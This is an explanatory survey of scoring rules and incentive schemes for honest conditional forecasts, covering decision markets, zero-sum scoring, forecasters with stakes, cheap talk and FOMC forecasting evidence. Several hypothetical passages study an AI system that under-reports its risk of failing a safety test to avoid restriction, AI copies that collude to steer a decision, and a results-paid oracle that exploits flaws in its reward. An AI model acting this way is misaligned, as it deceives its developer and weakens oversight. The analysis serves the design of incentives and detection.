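In a decision market, experts take turns revising a public set of conditional forecasts, and a decision maker then acts on the final version. Each expert's pay depends on how much its revision improved the forecast for the action taken. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider a project manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that the figure for B is right. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because it did not improve the forecast for B. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and lowers B's figure below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for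 improving the forecast for A.

Chen and colleagues solve this problem by having the decision maker give every action some chance of being chosen and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the agency in the programme example funds its favourite with probability 90% and the other programme with probability 10%. The other programme is funded only one time in ten, but its score is then multiplied by ten. On average, the forecaster gets the full score for both programmes, whichever is the favourite. Under the log score, honest reports give an expected total of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Understating A as 20% lowers the total to −1.479, because the understatement now has its full effect on the score for A.

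*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect any question unlikely to be marked. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

The body cannot exempt any action from the lottery. If an action has no chance of being chosen, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report. The same report is then best for both, so the score cannot give each of them a strict incentive to state its own belief.

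The drawback of this remedy is that the agency sometimes funds the worse programme. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, the overall chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. A smaller chance reduces this loss but means the score must be multiplied by a larger number when the unlikely action is taken. If the chance is one in a thousand, that score is multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the probability approaches zero, there is no limit to what the organiser of a decision market might have to pay.

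A body may also be unable to commit to giving every action some chance. A hospital that believed the forecasts would have to withhold useful care from some patients just to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to take each action, and that training an AI model on very rare actions takes very large amounts of data. Chen and colleagues weaken the requirement slightly in their 2014 paper. Forecasters need only believe that every action has some chance of being taken, and the body can read the forecasts before it sets the odds. It can therefore make the worst actions very unlikely, though it can't rule them out.

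### Paying the forecaster by results

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2020) gives up symmetry instead. The body pays the forecaster in proportion to the body's utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is for the body. Chen and colleagues (2014) describe a similar arrangement, in which a company choosing between solar and wind energy offers one expert a percentage of the profit.

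The forecaster's expected reward rises and falls with the body's expected utility, so it is highest when the body takes the best action. An honest conditional forecast leads the body to take that action, so the forecaster can't gain by misreporting. The body can act on the forecast every time and never has to choose an action at random.

However, many false reports give the forecaster the same expected reward as honest ones. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, honest reports of 50% and 25% lead the agency to fund programme A, and the forecaster expects 0.5. Reports of 99% and 1% also lead the agency to fund A, so the forecaster still expects 0.5. The agency can rely on the recommendation but not on the reported probabilities, which it may need for planning.

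Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, or the forecaster might again prefer a worse but more predictable action. In the programme example that difference is 0.25, so the agency could add 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). Honest reports then earn 0.65, reports of 99% and 1% earn about 0.60, and steering the agency to B earns about 0.41. The guarantee holds only if the body knows in advance that its options are clearly unequal, and they may not be when the decision is close.

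The more serious difficulty is specifying the body's utility in a formula. While accuracy scoring gives a forecaster an incentive only to make outcomes predictable, a forecaster rewarded by results has an incentive to bring about whatever the formula counts as good, and will exploit any flaw in it. If a hospital rewards the forecaster by the number of patients discharged, the forecaster has a reason to make early discharge look safe. Rewarding an oracle AI by results is also a large concession, because an oracle was meant to have no goals of its own. Hudson also points out that an action may change what the body values or its ability to report its utility.

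Chen and colleagues identify two further limits of their method in their 2014 paper. It works with a single expert, and they leave open how several experts could combine their knowledge and share the credit. It also works only for certain kinds of preference. For example, a hospital that would rather toss a coin between two patients than choose either outright could not use it.

### Scoring only the error

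Steering pays because it reduces the uncertainty term, *b*(1 − *b*), in the expected Brier score. Boeken and colleagues propose to remove that term and charge the forecaster only for the squared gap between the report and the true probability. The body doesn't know the true probability, but it can estimate the gap if it takes the same action in several similar cases. Let *r* be the report, *n* the number of cases and *m* the share of them in which the event happened. The penalty is

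(*m* − *r*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

The observed share *m* differs from the true probability by chance, which makes the first term too large on average. On average, the second term exactly cancels this excess, even with only two cases. Suppose the true probability is 50% and the forecaster reports 50%. Half the time, the event happens in one of the two cases, and the penalty is −0.25. Otherwise it happens in both or neither, and the penalty is +0.25. The average penalty is zero, as it should be for a perfect forecast. If the forecaster reports 20% instead, the average penalty is 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap.

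The method also works when there is no deciding body. In the inflation example, the only report with no gap is the honest 70%, so a forecaster penalized for the gap would give it. The theorem requires only that a correct forecast exists. The method goes beyond ordinary scoring rules because the penalty depends on a group of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

In the programme example, though, lying no longer lowers the expected penalty, but it doesn't raise it either. A forecaster that reports honestly expects a penalty of zero on programme A, and one that understates A and reports honestly on B expects a penalty of zero on B. Even a slight additional reason to prefer B would therefore be enough to lead the forecaster to lie. For lying to raise the expected penalty, the agency would still have to fund A some of the time.

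The need for repeated cases is also a severe limit. A hospital treats many similar patients, and a regulator might supervise many similar banks, but a central bank setting interest rates never faces the same decision twice. With few cases, the penalties are also very noisy, as the swings between −0.25 and +0.25 show. Noise doesn't matter to an ideal forecaster that maximizes its expected score, but it makes the incentive hard to learn from experience.

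### Zero-sum scoring

Hudson drops the assumption that there is only one forecaster. Under zero-sum scoring, two or more forecasters predict the outcome of every action the body could take, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These final scores add up to zero, but the body can add a fixed amount to each one without changing the incentives.

When reports conflict, the body in Hudson's main theorem uses only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to programmes A and B, whose true chances of success are still 50% and 25%. Each pair of reports gives the figure for A first, and the last two columns show expected log scores after the subtraction.

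| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Programme funded | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | A | +0.223 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 60% | B | +0.253 | −0.253 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |

A lone forecaster gained by understating A. With two forecasters, if forecaster 2 understates A, the agency still funds A because forecaster 1 honestly forecasts 50%, and forecaster 2 loses 0.223. If forecaster 2 overstates B instead, the agency funds B, but forecaster 2's forecast for B is then worse than forecaster 1's.

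A forecaster would gain no advantage by steering the agency from A to B, even if it could do so without giving an inaccurate forecast for B. The outcome is easier to predict under B, which improves the log score by 0.131, but both forecasters get this improvement, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

When both forecasters understate A, the agency funds the wrong programme and neither forecaster loses. But either forecaster could gain 0.223 at the other's expense by switching to an honest 50% for A, which would get A funded. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, so the reports in the last row are not an equilibrium.

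Hudson's proof generalizes this reasoning. In equilibrium every forecaster must expect a score of zero. With two forecasters, this is because one that expected less could copy the other and get zero. If a forecaster overstates how good a poor action is, enough for the body to take it, another can earn more than zero by reporting honestly on that action. If a forecaster understates how good the best action is, another can earn more than zero by reporting honestly on it and getting the body to take it. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the body takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all forecasters are honest about that action.

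Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can give such a guarantee whatever the body's preferences are. Roughly speaking, if the forecasters' combined score were higher under some actions than under others, at least one forecaster could have a reason to steer the body's choice. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to deliberately build in the competition. The theorem does not rule out payment by results, which is not symmetric, or scoring only the error, which uses more than one outcome.

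### Where zero-sum scoring can fail

The guarantee assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another about a particular action, it gains most when the body takes that action, like the expert in the decision market. Suppose two forecasters agree that developer B has an 80% chance of finishing on time. For developer A the true chance is 70%, but only forecaster 1 knows this, and forecaster 2 believes it is 50%. If both are honest, the manager hires B and both score zero. If forecaster 1 claims 81% for A, the manager hires A, even though B is more likely to finish on time. Under the Brier score, forecaster 1 loses 0.012 on average for its exaggeration and forecaster 2 loses 0.040 for its error, so forecaster 1 scores 0.028 better.

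Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasts come from the same AI model, and small differences between the two did not lead to dishonesty in Hudson's training experiments. But two copies of one model are also the most likely to collude. Colluding cannot raise their combined score, which is always zero, but if they share some other interest in programme B, they can both understate A and get B chosen without lowering their scores. The only protection is that each could earn 0.223 by betraying the other, and that may not deter copies with a common aim. Forecasters built separately would be less likely to collude but more likely to know different things.

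In practice, a body that hears one optimistic and one pessimistic forecast may also be unwilling to ignore the pessimist, as the rule of using only the most favourable forecast requires. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts works when there are exactly two forecasters and the body's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, a lone honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough. Honesty then prevails if the others can coordinate against a liar, but forecasters who can do that might also be able to collude. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, offers another solution, in which the body usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves one forecaster out at random.

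Incentives to report honestly are weaker for actions that the body does not take. In the programme example, if both forecasters are honest about A, a forecaster can misstate B's chance within wide limits. A report above 50% would lead the agency to fund B. If the report is too low, the rival can overstate B's chance, get B funded and gain from the first forecaster's larger error. Under the log score, any report between about 8% and 50% is safe, although the true chance is 25%. Under the Brier score, even 0% is safe. An agency that wants to know B's chance, perhaps because B is its fallback, therefore can't rely on the forecasts.

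Hudson shows that, when forecasters compete, the body can randomise over only the actions it would find acceptable if it knew the truth, and still get honest forecasts for all of them. A hospital would therefore never have to risk a treatment it knows is terrible, as it might under Chen and colleagues' method. The body could also deliberately take actions on which the forecasters disagree. In theory this rewards honesty about every action, but in practice any small error in a forecast could then determine the decision.

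The diner can avoid leaving the choice of dish open by listing every dish at every restaurant. This makes the list long, but Hudson shows that the body can find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

### Many small traders

The traders in the prediction market that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse also end up close to a fixed point, but this is because each has little influence, whereas Hudson's forecasters are honest because influence brings them no relative advantage. With many small traders, the distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to each trader's weight but never quite disappears. In the inflation example, going from ten equal forecasters to a hundred would lower each report from about 70.5% to about 70.05%. With zero-sum scoring, two forecasters are enough to eliminate the distortion,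 provided that Hudson's assumptions hold.

The small-trader result also concerns a single forecast of an event whose probability changes smoothly with the forecast. When a body picks the action with the best forecast, a small change in a forecast can switch its choice, so having many participants doesn't guarantee a good decision. In a decision market, where each expert revises the public forecast directly, the last expert to revise it can change the decision alone, however many others took part.

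Averaging prevents this, but it also stops any single forecaster from correcting a decision based on false reports. Suppose a thousand forecasters report on programmes A and B, the agency averages their reports, and each forecaster is paid for its own accuracy. If all are honest, the agency funds A, and one lie would not change that. But if all of them put A at 20%, the agency funds B, and it would still do so if one of them reported honestly. That forecaster would be paid no more for correcting its figure for A, because the agency would never learn how A would have turned out.

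## Forecasters with a stake in the decision or in their own treatment

The scoring rules discussed so far mostly assume that a forecaster wants only a good score. Boutilier's weather forecaster also wants the kickback, and an AI system might have something to gain if its developer does not restrict its use. Such a forecaster weighs the gain against the accuracy it gives up.

### The size of the distortion

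As a simple illustration, suppose a forecaster cannot affect an event but benefits from every increase in the probability it reports. It believes the event has probability *b* and reports *r*. Let *s* be what it would gain by raising its report from 0% to 100%, and let *w* be the weight it places on its Brier score. Its expected payoff is

*s r* − *w* [*b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)²].

Each extra point of exaggeration brings the same benefit, but costs more accuracy than the point before. The benefit and the cost are equal when *s* = 2*w*(*r* − *b*), so the best report is

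*r* = *b* + *s*/(2*w*).

With *w* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the forecaster reports five percentage points above its belief. If it believes 40%, it reports 45%, gaining 0.005 from the higher report and losing 0.0025 in accuracy. With *s* = −0.1, the forecaster benefits from a lower report and reports five points below its belief.

Raising *w* from 1 to 10 reduces the shading to half a point. No finite weight eliminates it, because a tiny exaggeration incurs almost no penalty.

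The necessary weight can also be very expensive. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, give the example of a city that asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Suppose it spends $1 million for each percentage point of forecast risk, and its only expert has ties to a construction company and receives 1% of the spending. The expert's *s* is then $1 million. If the city also deducts $1 million times the Brier score from the expert's fee, then by the formula the expert exaggerates the risk by 50 percentage points. To reduce this to five points, the city would have to stake $10 million on the accuracy of one forecast.

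Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. If experts may have their own stakes and the decision depends at all on their beliefs, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' combined stakes divided by the budget.

Consulting more experts reduces the distortion. Suppose the city averaged forecasts from ten experts, who split the stake and the accuracy payments that a single expert would have had. Together they would distort the spending only a tenth as much as that one expert. But each would earn less for being accurate, and so have less reason to work hard on the forecast.

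Stock analysts are a well-studied human example. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, review evidence that analysts' forecasts are too optimistic, which may help their employers win investment-banking business and earn trading commissions. Among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic had more successful careers. Members of central bank committees may have a similar reason to bias the forecasts they publish, since they also vote on policy.

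### Known and unknown stakes

If the deciding body knows *s* and *w*, it can subtract the shading and read a report of 45% as 40%. The forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating more in anticipation, because subtracting a constant doesn't change what each extra point is worth to it. The correction fails only at the top of the scale, where the forecaster reports every belief above 95% as 100%.

The body can also correct the payment instead of the report, which Boutilier calls a compensation rule. If the mayor knows that the weather forecaster will receive a $50 kickback if she books the banquet facility, she can deduct $50 from the forecaster's fee when she books it. The kickback and the deduction cancel out, leaving only the reward for accuracy, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly.

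Neither correction works if the body doesn't know the stake. If *s* is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, for example, the body can't tell whether a report of 45% comes from a belief of 40% or 50%. A long record of forecasts would reveal a constant stake, but not one that changes from question to question.

Boutilier shows that if the body knows only a range for the forecaster's stake, it can limit misreporting but can't rule it out. It can still choose a scoring rule that penalizes errors most heavily near the thresholds where they would change its decision. If the mayor moves the ceremony indoors when the chance of rain passes 40%, she needs to deter false reports near 40% but can tolerate a report of 85% from a forecaster who believes 80%. Wüthrich and colleagues similarly concentrate payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. For a family of decision functions made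 of straight segments, their scheme comes close to the smallest distortion that any scheme could guarantee.

Bribes are easier to prevent than an expert's own stake in the decision. A construction company that promises an expert a share of the city's spending must pay that share of all the spending, but it profits only from the spending that the bribe adds. If the city rewards accuracy strongly enough, the profit from the added spending won't cover the bribe, and a rational company won't offer one. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a finite budget can then be enough to make the expert completely honest, provided the city would always spend something.

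### When the report decides the forecaster's treatment

As a second example, suppose a developer asks its AI system how likely the system is to fail a coming safety test, and restricts the system's use if the reported risk is 10% or higher. The test takes place either way, and the developer scores the forecast with the Brier score. Suppose also that avoiding restriction is worth as much to the system as a 0.01 improvement in its score, which is a hundredth of the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

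A system that believes its risk is 14% can gain 0.01 by reporting just under 10%, which worsens its expected score by 0.04 squared, or 0.0016. For any belief *b* above 10%, the same report worsens the expected score by (*b* − 0.10)², which is less than 0.01 until *b* reaches 20%. The system therefore reports every belief between 10% and 20% as just under 10%, and reports higher beliefs honestly. This effectively raises the developer's threshold from 10% to 20%.

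The range of misreported beliefs is the square root of the ratio of the benefit to the weight on accuracy. The developer must therefore quadruple the weight to halve the range, whereas doubling it halved the shading in the first example. If avoiding restriction were worth 0.81, the system would report just under 10% even when it was almost certain to fail.

A developer that knew the stake could compensate for it, for example by adding 0.01 to the system's score whenever it reported 10% or more. The developer could also move the threshold. With four times the original weight on accuracy, the misreported range would be five points wide, so a threshold of 5% would restrict the systems whose true risk was above 10%. If the developer misjudged the stake, it would restrict too many systems or too few.

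A single report of 9.9% is not suspicious, but over many tests, reports would cluster just below 10%, with none between 10% and 20%. The systems that reported just under 10% would also fail more often than they reported.

### When nothing penalizes a false report

Many advisers never receive a score. Economists call their messages cheap talk if the adviser loses nothing by sending them and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much such messages can convey when the adviser and listener want different things.

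Suppose a hospital asks a forecaster what share of its beds to keep free for an epidemic. The right share for the hospital, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the forecaster knows it. The forecaster sends a message and the hospital then chooses a share *a*. Their payoffs are

hospital: −(*a* − *x*)²

forecaster: −(*a* − *x* − *c*)².

The hospital wants *a* to equal *x*, while the forecaster wants it to be higher by the bias *c*. Both know the bias.

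Suppose the bias *c* is 0.12 and the hospital believes every report. When the right share is 0.40, the forecaster will say 0.52. If the hospital expects this and subtracts 0.12, the forecaster will say 0.64, and so on. Under the Brier score, the growing penalty stopped the exaggeration at five points, but here nothing stops it. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the hospital knows the bias exactly.

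Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the forecaster says only which of several intervals contains *x*, and the hospital chooses the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the forecaster must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would misreport nearby values. Its preferred share there, which is *c* above the boundary, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This happens only if each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*c*. With *N* intervals, the length of the first is therefore

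(1 − 2*cN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*,

and *N* can be no larger than keeps this length positive.

With a bias of 0.12 and two intervals, the first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. With three intervals, that length would be negative, so two is the maximum. The forecaster can only report "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the hospital chooses 0.13 after the first report and 0.63 after the second. When *x* is 0.20, the forecaster would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it has no reason to lie. When *x* is 0.30, it would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it prefers to say "above".

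The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column is the square root of the hospital's average squared error. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose the first four biases for a test of language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026).

| Bias | Number of intervals | Boundaries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
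| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

A bias of one percentage point leads to a typical error of about six points, because the forecaster can credibly report only an interval, not a precise number. The intervals are narrowest at the low end, where the forecaster says that few beds are needed, against its own interest. Once the bias reaches 25 points, its messages carry no information.

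With a bias of 0.12, the forecaster also does worse than it would if it could commit to honesty, with an average loss of about 0.050 instead of 0.014. Less informative equilibria also exist, including one in which the hospital ignores every message. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the most informative equilibrium if they had to choose before the forecaster learned *x*.

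A weak penalty for lying may not help much. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied advisers who can send both messages that carry no penalty for lying and messages that do. As the penalty becomes small, the model approaches pure cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty at all.

### Forecasters who want to look skilled

A forecaster with no interest in the decision may still want a reputation for being well informed. This can push its reports towards the consensus, as Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

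Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2% next year, while a forecaster's own research, taken alone, points to 4%. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Evaluators who assume the forecast is honest will infer that the research pointed to 4%, and will later judge the research by comparing 4% with actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so it expects its research to look one point too high. If it forecasts 2.5% instead, the evaluators will infer that its research pointed to 3%, which matches the growth it expects. The forecaster therefore looks best informed by moving towards what everyone already believes, even though this makes the forecast less accurate.

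Evaluators who understand this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value. In equilibrium, the forecaster can credibly convey whether its research points above or below the public expectation, but not how far. Its reports are therefore vague, as in the hospital example, rather than systematically biased. The conflict of interest comes entirely from the forecaster's wish to look accurate.

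A forecaster's tendency to stay close to the consensus depends on whether it knows how good its information is. Marinovic and colleagues note that a forecaster that knows this may choose a bold forecast to signal confidence. This might explain a finding they cite, that older and more established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate predictions.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test of the reputational theory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this because a strong shared expectation gives people more reason to conform.

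### Forecasters who want to win

Contests push forecasts away from the consensus. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum consider forecasters who hold identical beliefs and whose employers value the publicity from being right when others are wrong.

Suppose a hundred forecasters agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 1% and a 30% chance of being 3%. Those who are right share a prize. If all of them forecast 2%, each expects 0.4% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of winning the whole prize. Others will switch to 1% or 3% until 40 forecast 2%, 30 forecast 1% and 30 forecast 3%. Each then expects 1% of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. The published forecasts suggest wide disagreement, although everyone believes the same thing.

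If employers pay for accuracy as well as publicity, forecasts cluster more tightly around the consensus. Forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity should therefore stray furthest from it.

Laster and colleagues checked this against 1,197 forecasts of US growth that the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who stand to gain most from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for internal planning, differed by 0.37 points. This fits the theory, but the difference may also exist because independent forecasters used more unusual methods, or because independent forecasting attracted people with more unusual opinions.

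### Which motive prevails among economic forecasters

When forecasters care about both reputation and winning, the two motives bias their forecasts in opposite directions. Marinovic and colleagues find that the biases cancel only when the motives are balanced in one exact proportion. They estimated the balance from 1,318 growth forecasts published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. Given how unreliable the forecasters' private information appeared to be, an honest forecaster would have given it a weight of 0.13 and public information the remaining 0.87. The estimated weight on private information was 0.27, which suggests that the wish to win by standing out was stronger than the concern for reputation.

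One way to check for misreporting is to compare public forecasts with anonymous ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which withholds respondents' names partly so that they can report what they really believe. But Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to industry experts, respondents often submit the forecasts they have already prepared for publication. When they do, their anonymous answers are not independent evidence of what they believe.

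Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, also tested for the strategic motive by comparing the Philadelphia survey with the Federal Reserve's internal staff forecasts, which cover the same variables but stay confidential for five years. They found that survey respondents give too little weight to public information, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their other information, but they found no such pattern in the staff forecasts. This supports the strategic explanation, though the staff also differ from private forecasters in resources and methods.

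Overconfidence could produce much the same pattern without misreporting. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reproduced many features of the survey by assuming that respondents sincerely overrate their private information. In their estimates, forecasters underestimate the typical size of the errors in this information by a factor of two to five. The paper doesn't rule out strategic motives. There is fairly strong evidence that these forecasters rely too much on their own information, but it doesn't settle whether they believe the forecasts they publish.

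A body that uses only the average forecast may benefit from the exaggeration. Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, the truth is 4%, and many forecasters have private estimates scattered evenly around the truth. If each gives the private estimate a weight of 0.13, the average forecast is 2.26%. With a weight of 0.27, it is 2.54%, which is closer to the truth. Averaging cancels the errors in private estimates but not the error in the shared public information. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting makes the average forecast 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs.

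### When an AI system would fit these models

The stake formula would apply to an AI system that tended to favour one decision but also had some tendency towards accuracy. Training could produce both tendencies. For example, a developer might reward a shopping assistant for sales and also for accurate forecasts of how long products last. The relative size of the two rewards would influence how much the assistant shaded its forecasts, but the developer could not infer *s* and *w* directly from the rewards, because a system need not learn the exact trade-off they imply. A system in use typically receives no score, so the developer would have to retrain it to increase the weight on accuracy.

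In the restriction example, the system must also recognize that its answer affects its own use, have some idea of the threshold, and tend to avoid restriction. It could learn this tendency without any wish to survive if reports of low risk led to higher rewards during training.

Cheap talk theory applies only to a system that has a lasting bias and adapts its messages to how the listener interprets them. If a system always added 12 points to its forecasts, a body with enough past cases could subtract them, so the theory would not fit. A system would be closer to Crawford and Sobel's forecaster if it worked out that the body was subtracting 12 points and added 24 instead.

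The reputational theory applies to an AI system only if the system's reports respond to how well informed it appears. Human raters could create an incentive to appear well informed if they judged forecasts before the outcomes were known. Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters who cared only about reputation, and whose evaluators never saw the outcome, would repeat the public expectation. Raters who rewarded whatever sounded reasonable could push an AI system to do the same.

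A contest can favour exaggeration even if no system is trying to win or has a stake in the result. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model on a few questions and keeps the one with the best score. An overconfident version would usually score worse over many questions, but on a short test it may come first by luck.

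## Evidence from central bank committees

Unlike private economic forecasters, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, help decide policies that will change the economy they forecast. The Federal Reserve releases their named individual forecasts about ten years later. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, knew of no other central bank whose public records let researchers match each member's forecasts to their votes.

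### How members submit their forecasts

At full strength, nineteen people take part in the committee's meetings. Seven are governors, who are appointed by the US president and work in Washington. The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Each bank's directors elect its president for five years. As Eichler and Lähner explain in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, the governors and the president of the New York bank always vote, while the other eleven bank presidents rotate through four one-year voting seats. Presidents without a vote still attend every meeting and submit forecasts.

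Four times a year, participants in the Federal Reserve's policy meetings submit projections for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, along with the path of interest rates they consider appropriate. The *Summary of Economic Projections* (June 2025) covers each year to 2027 and the longer run. Its dot plot shows the interest rates with one dot per participant and no names, and the chair discusses the projections at a press conference.

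Until 2007 members forecast only twice a year, in February and July, for a report to Congress. The report gave the range of their forecasts and a "central tendency", which left out the three highest and three lowest. In 2010 the economist David Romer published the first collection of forecasts that identified each member by name, and most of the research on strategic forecasting uses his data or later additions to it. These studies cover 1992 to 2005 at most, before the committee began publishing the dot plot in 2012.

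In those years, members prepared forecasts before the meeting, discussed them there and could revise them afterwards. The final version came after the vote on interest rates, so only the earlier version could influence that vote. The final version could still affect later meetings and opinion outside the committee.

No scoring rule applies to these forecasts. Members lose no pay for a bad forecast, and they have often left office by the time the forecasters' names are published. The projections are therefore close to cheap talk, although colleagues who hear a member's forecasts over the years can judge how reliable those forecasts are.

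### What each projection assumes

Federal Reserve participants may each base their forecasts on a different policy path. The Fed asks them to assume "appropriate monetary policy", which it defines as the path each participant thinks would best achieve his or her interpretation of maximum employment and stable prices. A dot therefore shows the interest rate a participant thinks the committee should set, which may differ from the rate the participant expects it to set.

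A member's projection covers only the policy that member prefers, unlike a full conditional forecast. If a central bank wanted to score its members, it could therefore do so fairly only for those whose assumed policy was adopted.

The assumption also means that members who agree about the economy can give different forecasts. Suppose two members agree that inflation in two years will be 3% if the interest rate stays at 4%, and that raising the rate by one percentage point would lower inflation by half a point. One wants to keep the rate at 4% and the other wants 5%. If each honestly forecasts inflation under the rate they want, the first projects 3% and the second 2.5%. The member who favours tighter policy therefore gives the lower inflation forecast.

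### Forecasts and votes

Committee members who favour tight policy give higher inflation forecasts. For each half-year from 1992 to 2005, Schultefrankenfeld measured how far the interest rate each member voted for was from the majority's choice, and how far that member's next forecast was from the committee's most common forecast. The data contained 191 forecasts three quarters ahead, and 139 each at one and five quarters ahead.

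Members who had voted for higher rates than the majority gave higher inflation forecasts and, to a smaller extent, lower unemployment forecasts. One quarter and three quarters ahead, the difference in inflation forecasts was larger than the difference in preferred interest rates. A member who voted throughout the half-year for a rate a quarter of a point higher would forecast inflation more than a quarter of a point above the most common forecast. When Schultefrankenfeld analyzed bank presidents and governors separately, only the presidents' dissents significantly predicted their inflation forecasts.

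One possible reason for this pattern is shading. The economist Michael McCracken argued in 2009 that members who want higher rates have an incentive to forecast high inflation whatever the state of the economy, because a high forecast strengthens their case. Another possible reason is that members who sincerely expect high inflation vote for higher rates.

Schultefrankenfeld suggests a third reason. A member who wanted higher rates but lost the vote expects policy to be looser than they wanted, and so raises their inflation forecast. This member doesn't follow the instruction to assume appropriate policy, but is honest about the economy. This can explain the direction of the pattern but probably not its size. A one-point change in interest rates would have to move inflation by more than one percentage point within nine months, and economists generally estimate that the effect is slower and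 weaker.

Schultefrankenfeld looked for exaggeration by comparing 124 July forecasts with the same members' February forecasts for the same year. When their preferred interest rate changed, members who had recently started or stopped dissenting revised their inflation forecasts less than members whose voting status stayed the same. He concludes that members do not exaggerate their forecasts to underline their views on policy, since a member who did so would presumably revise sharply when starting to dissent.

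This evidence is fairly weak. Schultefrankenfeld describes the estimate as a simple correlation and accepts that two-way causation may bias it. A member could also exaggerate steadily, before and after a dissent. The study covers only people who had voted at least once in the preceding half-year, so it provides little evidence about bank presidents who had no vote and could influence policy only through their statements and forecasts.

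### Members without a vote

Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voting Federal Reserve Bank presidents who favour tighter policy systematically forecast more inflation than the consensus, while those who favour looser policy forecast less. Tillmann concludes that non-voters use their forecasts to influence policy because they can't vote on it.

In a related study, *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, Rülke and Tillmann (2010) used forecasts from 1992 to 1998 to test whether members exaggerate. When a member forecasts more inflation than the others do, actual inflation should fall below that forecast about half the time if the forecast is honest, and more often if it is exaggerated. The same reasoning applies to forecasts below the consensus, except that the test counts how often inflation exceeds them. The test averages the two frequencies, so 0.5 indicates no distortion,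 a higher number indicates exaggeration, and a lower number indicates that members stay too close to the consensus.

| Inflation forecasts | Test statistic | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All members, one quarter ahead | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| All members, three quarters ahead | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| All members, five quarters ahead | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Voters, all horizons | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
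| Non-voters, all horizons | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.70 |

The results for growth were close to 0.5, and the results for unemployment were clearly above 0.5 only for forecasts one quarter ahead. The inflation results would make sense if members exaggerate where it matters most for interest rates, although unemployment is also part of the committee's mandate.

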